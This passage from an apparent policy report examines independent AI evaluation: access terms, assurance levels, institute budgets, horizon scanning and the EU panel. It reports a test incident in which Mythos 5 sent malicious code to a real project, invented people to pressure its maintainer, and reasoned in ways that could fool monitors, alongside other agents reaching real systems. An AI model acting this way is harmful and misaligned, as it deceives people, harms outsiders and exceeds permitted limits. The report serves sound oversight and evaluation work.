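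Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called the company's September promise of embedded evaluators "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. According to NPR, OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety, and the three said afterwards that they worried it was backing away from the promise.

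OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, which it chose because they matter most for checking key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presents the program as meeting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, a claim that may well be true.

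The critics are right that these terms do not provide employee-like access, and Transluce agrees about its own part. OpenAI has a fair case for starting small, because the work is new and exposes a lot. But OpenAI knew this in September, when Altman made the larger promise. The planned second phase with Transluce will be a better test of whether OpenAI intends to keep that promise.

A law could make such promises less important. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission seek access to models through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would define this access to include model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. A regulator with those powers could ask to see internal records without waiting for a chief executive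 to offer them, but it would still need staff who could understand the records.

### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

OpenAI is only partly right that standards are missing. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues. It sets minimum requirements for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its rule on evaluators' shareholdings. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which an evaluation is done, so an evaluation could meet the standard and still use a poor test. It also wasn't written for every kind of project, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that it fits some real evaluations imperfectly. The forum has since outlined further conditions for embedded assessments.

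Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels":

- **AAL-1** is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organization. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
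- **AAL-3** would cover more of the company and take still less on trust.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. To reach AAL-4, auditors would need a way to know that the records they saw were complete, because a company that wanted to mislead them could keep a second set.

Transluce's pilot is a good case to score because Transluce has published its terms in detail and will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

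| Measure | In the pilot's favor | Against it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1: independence | No payment from OpenAI, and editorial control | OpenAI approves the staff | Strong |
| AEF-1: access | Raw chains of thought, internal tests and transcripts | OpenAI selects the material and decides on requests for more | Adequate for a narrow question |
| AEF-1: transparency | Transluce can publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals and the effect of redactions | No public results on internal-only models | Mixed |
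| Assurance level | More non-public information than most outsiders get | Six weeks on one part of OpenAI's safety work | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |

These scores are judgments made before the work has started, and they would fall if OpenAI refused an important request. The pilot can't reach AAL-2 however well it goes, because Transluce isn't examining OpenAI's security, its governance or most of its internal use of AI. That scope is acceptable for a six-week study, as long as nobody later cites the study as proof that OpenAI as a whole is safe.

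### A conclusion without its evidence

Suppose Apollo reports that OpenAI's models haven't tried to work against the company during internal use, and OpenAI leaves that conclusion in the report but redacts the evidence for it.

A reader can still infer that a competent group saw the evidence and was willing to put its name to the conclusion. That has some value, and people rely on doctors and accountants in much the same way. But the reader can't tell how strong the evidence was. If OpenAI's models carried out 10 million internal tasks and Apollo found no attempts in a random sample of 10,000, a common statistical rule would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at about 3 divided by the sample size, or 3 in 10,000. There could then have been as many as 3,000 attempts among the 10 million tasks. With a sample of a million, that limit falls to about 30. Apollo could report "we found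 no attempts" in either case, and both limits assume that it would recognize every attempt it saw.

The evaluator should therefore try to keep the sample size, the sampling method and its confidence in the result in the published report, even if it has to remove every example. These details seldom reveal trade secrets. If OpenAI thought the total number of tasks was commercially sensitive, the report could give a range instead.

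A damaging conclusion that survives the developer's review is fairly credible, since the developer had every reason to contest it. The developer has less reason to contest a reassuring conclusion, and the redacted material may include facts that would have made readers less comfortable. Apollo's terms allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. If the evaluator says the main evidence was redacted, readers should treat the conclusion as expert testimony that they can't check.

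A second reader can check redactions by comparing the full report with the version the public will read. Anthropic made this possible for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by giving METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will be able to make the same comparison with Transluce's findings. A government institute or a rival evaluator would be more convincing than the committee, because neither belongs to the organization under review.

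### Researchers who test without permission

Many researchers test released products through ordinary accounts. They have no contract with the developer, so no redaction clause applies to their findings, but the developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

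The usual proposal is a safe harbor, a promise that researchers who follow certain rules won't be punished for testing. A developer can write one into its terms of use, or lawmakers can enact one. The developer's version is quicker, but the company can withdraw it and decides who broke the rules. Brundage and colleagues want both developers and lawmakers to provide safe harbors, provided researchers follow established good practice. They also warn against leaving a gap in liability. For example, a researcher who privately reports a way past a chatbot's filters should be protected, but one who copies customers' conversations while testing should still be liable for doing so.

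A good-faith researcher and an attacker may type the same requests. A developer that waits to see how someone uses the answers may act too late, so it has a legitimate reason to suspend suspicious accounts quickly. It could ask researchers to register first, but they would then need its permission to test, and it could turn away critics. An independent body could instead keep the register and vouch for researchers whose accounts the developer suspends. Developers would then have less excuse for shutting out critics, and attackers would have to get past the body's checks.

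## Staff, budgets and computing resources

An evaluator with inside access to a developer still needs staff who understand what they find and computers to run tests on. An evaluation body has capacity if it can run an evaluation, and repeat it later, without relying on people, money or computers from anyone with a stake in the result. It needs to repeat tests because developers change their models often. If an institute tests a model in March using the developer's free credits and can't afford to test the June version, it knows little about the product people are using in July.

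Hardly any evaluator has complete capacity in this sense. METR accepts free tokens from the companies it evaluates, and even a well-funded government institute depends on developers for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how the White House reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but more money or staff would not have let it test those models sooner.

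### What the government institutes have

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists put the ratio nearer to one-tenth, which would imply $100 million. UK AISI's initial funding of £100 million (about $125 million) isn't comparable with a yearly budget.

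CAISI's $10 million annual budget would cover the most intensive tests for only one to ten frontier models a year, even if it did nothing else, because testing each one takes $1 million to $10 million of labor at the rates used earlier. The center has agreements with several American developers and also assesses Chinese models. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on evaluation capacity, or at least 20 times the center's budget. The federation still thought in 2025 that the center's evaluations were rigorous and had earned it credibility with industry, even though its parent agency's offices were reportedly "crumbling".

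The federation proposed an expanded center with 80 to 150 technical staff and a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million. That is roughly $0.8 million to $1 million per technical employee, which also covers computing, security and support staff. UK AISI's figures are similar, at more than 100 technical staff and about $80 million. At the same rate, CAISSI's budget would support 10 to 12 technical staff. The hundreds of public auditors that Stein and colleagues envisaged in 2024 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

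The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than either institute but less documented experience of testing. It ran models in one of the three joint exercises that the international network of institutes has published, and it is not recorded as helping to design new tests for any of them. METR advises the Office under contract, which helps, but the Office needs its own experts to judge that advice.

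Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The federation cites an estimate that a government cluster for evaluating frontier models would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. That is about 1% to 3% of the 16,000 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate dates from 2025, and long tests of AI agents may need more now.

An institute that holds a model's weights becomes a target for foreign spies, and the federation warns that no existing data center or AI laboratory could reliably keep them out. It wants a small facility with no connection to outside networks, plus time on the Energy Department's computers for less sensitive work. Setting up the center would cost $155 million to $275 million.

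An evaluator could avoid much of this expense by running tests on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch the test or refuse to host the next one. That risk is acceptable for many evaluations, but not for those that use secret data, such as nuclear weapons designs, which a government can hardly load onto a company's servers.

### Finding and keeping evaluators

Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of the best candidates gained their skills at the companies that develop them. The AI Security Institute advertises that its recruits include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute pays less than the private sector and can't offer shares in a fast-growing company, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government.

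The institute advertises priority access to leading models, substantial computing resources and a close-knit team to recruits, so pay may not be decisive, at least for people willing to spend a few years in government. The American center has less to offer in these areas. The Associated Press reports departures without giving reasons, but two changes of director and a halt to most publication probably made it harder to keep staff.

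The federation proposes letting the center hire outside the usual civil service process, use the higher pay scales for senior specialists and scientists, and pay bonuses to people who stay. Faster hiring may help as much as the extra money, since a candidate with an offer from a developer is unlikely to wait six months for government paperwork. Britain's experience also suggests that an institute can recruit good people without matching industry pay. But other agencies need the same specialists, and higher pay at one office could simply move them there from elsewhere in government.

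Secondments can bring in people whom an institute could never hire outright, but the organization lending them may have a stake in the results. A cybersecurity agency has no obvious stake in how a model scores. An engineer on loan from OpenAI would know much more about OpenAI's models, but would also expect to return to the company. That engineer could help build testing tools but shouldn't judge OpenAI's results.

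Suppose an institute recruits 20 people a year from developers and imposes a one-year cooling-off period before they start. At any moment 20 qualified people are then waiting, which is a lot in such a small field. Either someone pays them to do nothing or some of them take other jobs. The institute would lose less by letting recruits start immediately, provided they sell their shares and do no work on their former employer's models for a year or two. A recruit might still be too hard on the former employer's rivals, so a colleague who came from elsewhere should check the recruit's conclusions.

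Certifying individual evaluators, as professional bodies certify accountants, would mainly help customers who can't judge skill themselves. Kalkar and colleagues expect independent verification organizations to range from established firms to single consultants, and a hospital hiring a consultant would have little besides a certificate to judge by. But they also describe evaluation methods as still maturing, so an exam would probably cover methods suited to older models. Safe handling of dangerous tests might be a better subject because the basic rules change more slowly.

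These remedies don't address the criticism that evaluators think too much like the developers they assess. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture" and object that current plans for outside evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks at frontier companies. An evaluator who came from a developer's safety team might test carefully for bioweapons risks but not think to examine the software that decides unemployment claims.

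The charge that shared careers and donors influence AI evaluation is more convincing about which tests get done than about their results, since no one has shown that the ties Bak-Coleman traced changed any finding. An institute that raises its pay to attract more people from developers will get more staff with the same outlook. It would do better to hire some staff from medicine, policing or banking.

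There is some evidence that new people change what gets tested. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined three projects that tested the safety of models in African languages. Only one included risks that Africans had defined from their own circumstances. In that project, Kenyan government staff wrote tasks about fraud and phishing.

### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

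Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of power over an evaluation. People with design authority decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. People with infrastructure authority control the computing power, data, funding and access to models. The paper also distinguishes people who set a test's rules from those who contribute tasks or translations under those rules and have much less control.

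| | Controls the resources | Doesn't control the resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls the design** | "Constrained independence": the evaluator can do its own work, within its means | "Dependent innovation": the evaluator designs a test but relies on others to run or continue it |
| **Doesn't control the design** | "Execution without design": the evaluator runs tests that others designed | "Extractive collaboration": the evaluator supplies data or labor for other people's work |

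The next questions in the framework are on what terms the evaluator gets its resources, whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and whether the evaluator needs anyone's approval to choose what it evaluates, publish or continue its work.

To apply it, the researchers searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently classified each project from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the donor generally can't withdraw it at will, and free credits from a technology company as only partly the evaluator's. This somewhat overstates the evaluator's control over grant money, because grants, like credits, run out.

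The paper classes four of the projects as extractive collaborations, five as dependent innovation, three as having constrained independence and only two as having high independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours on advanced chips, which the Hewlett Foundation paid for. A group of South African universities classified the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets using their own computers, some rented ones and volunteer labelers.

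The African research community Masakhane had much less control over Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. Masakhane's members designed the project and translated the questions, then ran them on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. OpenAI thus supplied some of the people and resources for a test of its own models, and could have stopped the work by ending access.

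Some institutions lack the staff to evaluate AI systems, even when the work needs little computing power. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona that ran on a single consumer graphics card, but Spanish researchers did all the design and analysis. The African hospitals lacked a team with the expertise and authority to evaluate the system, and more computing hardware wouldn't have changed that.

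Adan and colleagues find that control of resources goes along with independence, but they acknowledge that this is partly circular because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The more informative result is that no project got beyond partial independence by controlling the design alone. Twelve projects are too few for a statistical claim, and two of them ran no models. But all twelve depended on resources with an end date, which makes it hard to keep testing new models as they come out.

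The researchers next asked whether African poverty alone explained the problem. They recorded each member's role in the three joint tests published by the international network of institutes. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot on one open model. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so the other members' roles are unknown.

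| Institute | Exercises with a known role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US, Japan | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Canada is a rich country but did as little of either task as Kenya, so income can't fully explain which institutes did this work.

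Kenya's institute did more in the third exercise than in the second, but there is no record that it gained control over the means of testing. In the second exercise, Kenyan staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they built ten new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks. But Singapore's institute ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, wrote the instructions for human graders and led the analysis. Kenya's institute is permanent and has a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power or a right to run its own tasks again.

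In the third exercise, automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the grading model, and in most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice a bad Kiswahili grade had little control over the grader, but the records can't show that a different division of labor would have prevented the errors.

A division of labor isn't unfair in itself. Ten institutes don't each need to run the same test, and Canada or Kenya may have agreed to specialize in language work, though we can't tell from the documents whether they did. But if Kenya's staff want to know whether the next model is better at phishing in Kiswahili, they have to ask Singapore, because they have no right to rerun the test themselves.

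Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools afterwards. Meeting these requests costs little when the model is open. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, Sunbird's entire study used about $60 of computing time. Access to closed models is harder to get because the developer has to agree, and a small institute has less to offer in return. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, agreed on its first good-practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by that October.

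### Running tests safely

A competent evaluator also has to avoid harming anyone during a test, and UK AISI nearly failed to do so in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes a challenge in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

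In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute's own choices made the behavior possible. As was normal practice, staff had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters to test the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and admits that it didn't reconsider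 quickly enough as models improved.

No one was monitoring the test as it ran, either. The behavior began on July 25, but the institute's general security monitoring didn't detect unusual data leaving a test system until July 28. Staff then shut down every run within an hour. UK AISI is probably the best-staffed government evaluator in the world, so hiring more good researchers wouldn't have been enough to prevent this.

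Clearer instructions would have only partly solved the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added an instruction not to attack to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Evaluators usually put such a rule in the main instructions, where it may have more effect, but a failure rate near 12% is far too high when the target could be real.

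Asking the model about its intentions isn't a reliable check either. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 also tended to reason from weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. A monitor that judges a model by its written reasoning might accept this reasoning as valid. The alert that worked in July came from network traffic, which is a good reason to monitor what agents do as well as what they write.

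Private evaluators have also had trouble configuring test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organizations' systems during tests built by one evaluation partner. The partner told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

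UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Two months later, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. Several AISI teams had worked on tighter internet controls, monitoring during tests and safer test designs, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute now expects staff to justify internet access for each test, and it checks that agents can complete a task by the intended route. AISI (2026) later wrote that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

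Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds that evaluators should give agents as few permissions as possible, use passwords that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance is mainly for the senior managers who authorize tests, which seems right, since the British error was partly a management decision that nobody had revisited. Cutting off internet access would be safer still, but it could make a model look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers have internet access.

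All this takes staff time, and smaller institutes have little to spare. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn even UK AISI against overstretching its technical staff, though they also want it to help build a British testing industry and take on new research. A small institute could run its dangerous tests in a larger one's secure environment, but it would then be in Kenya's position, needing the larger institute's permission to repeat them.

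UK AISI is also sharing the records of the incident with METR for an independent review. This is a good precedent, because evaluators rarely submit to the kind of inspection they perform. But UK AISI is one of METR's donors, and a reviewer without that tie would be more convincing if it could find one with the same skills.

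## Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is the organized search for early signs of new capabilities and risks. Evaluation bodies use it to decide what to test and prepare for. UK AISI admitted after its July 2026 incident that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, a delay of the kind horizon scanning is meant to prevent.

Horizon scanning overlaps with evaluation, forecasting and incident monitoring. An evaluation measures what a model can do now, such as how well it can break into a test network. A forecast gives the probability of an event by a date, such as a 60% chance that a freely downloadable model will hack as well as today's best model by next June. Incident monitoring records what has already gone wrong, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required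 a report of that attack but may not cover future ones. Scanners draw on all three activities, but also look for things that nobody has yet thought to test, forecast or report.

### Five steps and how they fail

Horizon scanners start by gathering signals from research papers, system cards, incident reports, online forums and conversations with engineers. They tend to miss whatever isn't public. A new ability usually appears in a developer's internal models before outsiders hear of it, so an institute that tests unreleased models can spot it earlier than a research group that doesn't.

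Horizon-scanning teams then filter the signals they collect, most of which lead nowhere. Suppose a team collects 500 signals a year and only 10 matter. If its filter keeps 90% of the signals that matter and 10% of the rest, the team ends up with 9 important signals and 49 false ones, and misses one that matters. A stricter filter would save work but miss more important signals. Bad benchmarks add more false signals. When Epoch AI reviewed a batch of eight benchmarks, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

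The team then judges how plausible and how severe each remaining risk is. Recording the two judgments separately lets a colleague accept one and dispute the other. People often dismiss a danger because nothing like it has happened, or assume that last year's rate of progress will continue.

If a risk looks serious, somebody has to commission a test. For example, software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The usual failure at this step is to take so long over the test that newer models are out before it is finished.

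Finally, a warning has to reach someone with the power to act on it, and many go to people who can't act or don't have to. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). A flood of critical software vulnerabilities, nicknamed "Black October", followed that October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. The agencies' warning came about four months early, but it was a general call to action.

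### How much warning a scanner gets

Suppose an institute notices a new ability and needs nine months to build a test for it. If the ability doubles every three months, it will be eight times as great when the test is ready. In general, an ability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a real doubling time. The study measured how well models plan AI experiments. On each of eight research problems, the model proposed experiments, read the results and decided what to try next, while a separate AI agent did all the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the computing time the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert. The table shows how much growth the study's doubling times would produce in nine months.

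| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency since December 2025, best estimate | 3.0 months | 8-fold |
| The same, fast end of the 95% confidence interval | 1.7 months | 39-fold |
| The same, slow end | 5.0 months | 3.5-fold |
| Efficiency from 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months | 1.6-fold |
| Final score, however much computing time the model used | 14.6 months | 1.5-fold |

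An institute that relied on the old trend in December 2025 would have prepared for 1.6-fold growth by September, when actual growth was about eightfold. The choice of measure matters just as much, because final scores from the same experiments show no acceleration. Efficiency is the better guide for someone worried about AI speeding up AI research, while the final score is more useful for finding out whether models can get results that experts can't.

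Test builders should therefore aim at the models that will exist when they finish. If ability doubles every three months and a test takes nine months to build, a test whose hardest task demands four times today's ability would be obsolete three months before it was ready. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which the best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve. They spent about 30 hours per task on design and construction, or about 240 hours for all eight. Recruiting 24 experts and running 20 models took further time, but a good test evidently doesn't have to take nine months to build.

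For misuse, the important deadline is often the release of an equally capable open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated for Epoch AI in October 2026 that the best open-weight model performed as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A scanner who spots a new hacking ability in a closed model on its release day may have about half a year to warn people. A nine-month test would finish two or three months too late, while a three-month test would leave three or four months to fix software. Waiting 17 days for access, as UK AISI did in September, would use up nearly a tenth of that half-year.

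Half a year may be optimistic. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap looks shorter still for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3. Part of that difference may be due to timing, because Barry's estimate was for an earlier model, GLM-5.3.

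### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU AI Act's scientific panel has the strongest mandate of any horizon-scanning body, because the AI Office has to respond to its formal warnings, called "qualified alerts". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". Those conditions require high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

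The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Any panel member can start preparing an alert without being asked, but a majority, 31 of the 60 experts, must vote to send it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, such as demanding documents or testing the model, or to close the alert.

The regulation has several weaknesses. The two-week period starts only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can pause it by asking for more information. The Office must give reasons for refusing the panel's request for a developer's documents, but not for closing an alert. Experts are paid only for tasks that the Office requests, so they aren't paid for alerts they write on their own initiative. The majority vote also favors well-documented dangers over unusual early signs that only a few specialists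 understand.

The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. The Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

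The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in late November 2026, mentions no qualified alert so far. The panel held a special meeting in October after the summer's incidents and contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office sent requests because the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Most of the known questions are about past escapes, which is closer to incident monitoring than to horizon scanning. However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This question is an example of horizon scanning that reached an office with legal powers through ordinary advice, without an alert.

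### Reports that nobody has to answer

Other horizon-scanning bodies mostly publish reports and rely on others to act on them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of the institute's testing. Until then the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Trends are useful to ministers because they show how quickly a problem is growing, which a test of one model can't. Still, it is hard to trace any particular government decision to the report.

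Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit. The report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes published research, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps countries that disagree about policy accept the same evidence but also makes the report easy to ignore.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 members and must report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, 2026). The panel's preliminary report in July 2026 warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The basic problem of horizon scanning is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, as a summary reposted by beSpacific notes.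 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's first full report is due in 2027, and if AI keeps advancing at the pace of the last year, much of the report's evidence on capabilities could be out of date when it appears.

In the United States, the effect of a warning depends more on who the president listens to. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology can offer advice but, unlike the EU panel, can't require an agency to respond. The planned move of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House might help a warning get through.

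Epoch AI has no official mandate, so it can publish quickly and choose its own subjects. Its estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models have appeared every few months, far more often than the UN's reports will. But no one is required to read them, and a research group that depends on grants could stop covering a subject after governments had come to rely on its work.

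### Whether evaluators should do the scanning

Horizon scanners who work beside evaluators can get tests built sooner and learn which surprising scores are mistakes. UK AISI could estimate the open-weight gap because its own staff had been running the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023. A separate office would have had to ask for the data and might have misread it.

Scanners risk looking only for what their colleagues can measure. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's main areas as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and human influence, all of which the institute tests. The UN panel, which has no laboratory, also covers the economy, democracy, culture and child safety in its report. Even a careful test can give scanners a narrow view of a capability. Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of problem in their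 definition of research taste, but *TasteVal* gives every model a fixed problem, and they deliberately chose tasks with quick, easily verified results.

People who work in the same office may not pass warnings on to each other. UK AISI's staff were measuring rapid progress in AI systems' hacking abilities, but the institute also needed to make someone responsible for working out what that progress meant for its own tests.

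On balance it seems better to keep most scanners with evaluators, because the time saved is large compared with a six-month warning. A smaller outside group could look for risks that have no test yet and have the right to a written answer when it raises one. The EU's arrangement comes close to this, although the AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat. The panel also overlaps with the evaluators, since the European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage of AVERI. They know what a feasible test looks like, but the panel also needs members who look for risks without first considering how to test for them.

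### Scoring a scanner's record

A scanner can easily look good in hindsight by issuing many vague warnings and reminding people of the ones that came true. The Five Eyes warning is hard to score because almost any rise in cyberattacks would have confirmed it. To prevent this, scanners could keep a dated log of what they expect, by when, how likely it is, and what would prove them wrong. The log should include the signals they rejected. Sensitive entries could stay sealed for a year or two.

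Someone else could then check three things:

- how many warnings came true
- how many important developments the scanner missed
- how much time each correct warning gave people to prepare

An outsider should draw up the list of important developments, because scanners may not notice what they missed. For warnings with a probability, the reviewer could also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a scanner who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. The Brier score can't replace the list of misses, because a scanner could score well by predicting only easy things.

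Successful warnings can also look like false alarms. If a horizon scanner warns of an attack and companies fix their software, the attack may never happen. Predictions about what models will be able to do are therefore fairer to score than predictions about the harm they will cause, because fixing software such as Firefox protects its users without stopping the next model from being good at finding flaws.

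Some existing predictions are precise enough to check this way. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that the Kimi model, whose weights became public in November, matched the Claude model, from June, on three new simulated networks. That gap of about five months fits the estimate, though the range was wide and AISI was checking its own work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's capabilities index, higher than its earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

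## Standards for tests and for acceptable results

People use the word "standard" to mean either a test standard or a threshold. A test standard sets out how to do a test, including which tasks to use, how to score the answers and what to record. A threshold is a result that triggers a stated consequence, such as added safeguards or a halt to release. Gujarat's pollution auditors had both, because they could measure a plant's pollution and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI evaluators often have a test standard but no threshold. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, which was above the trend, but nobody has decided which score would be too high.

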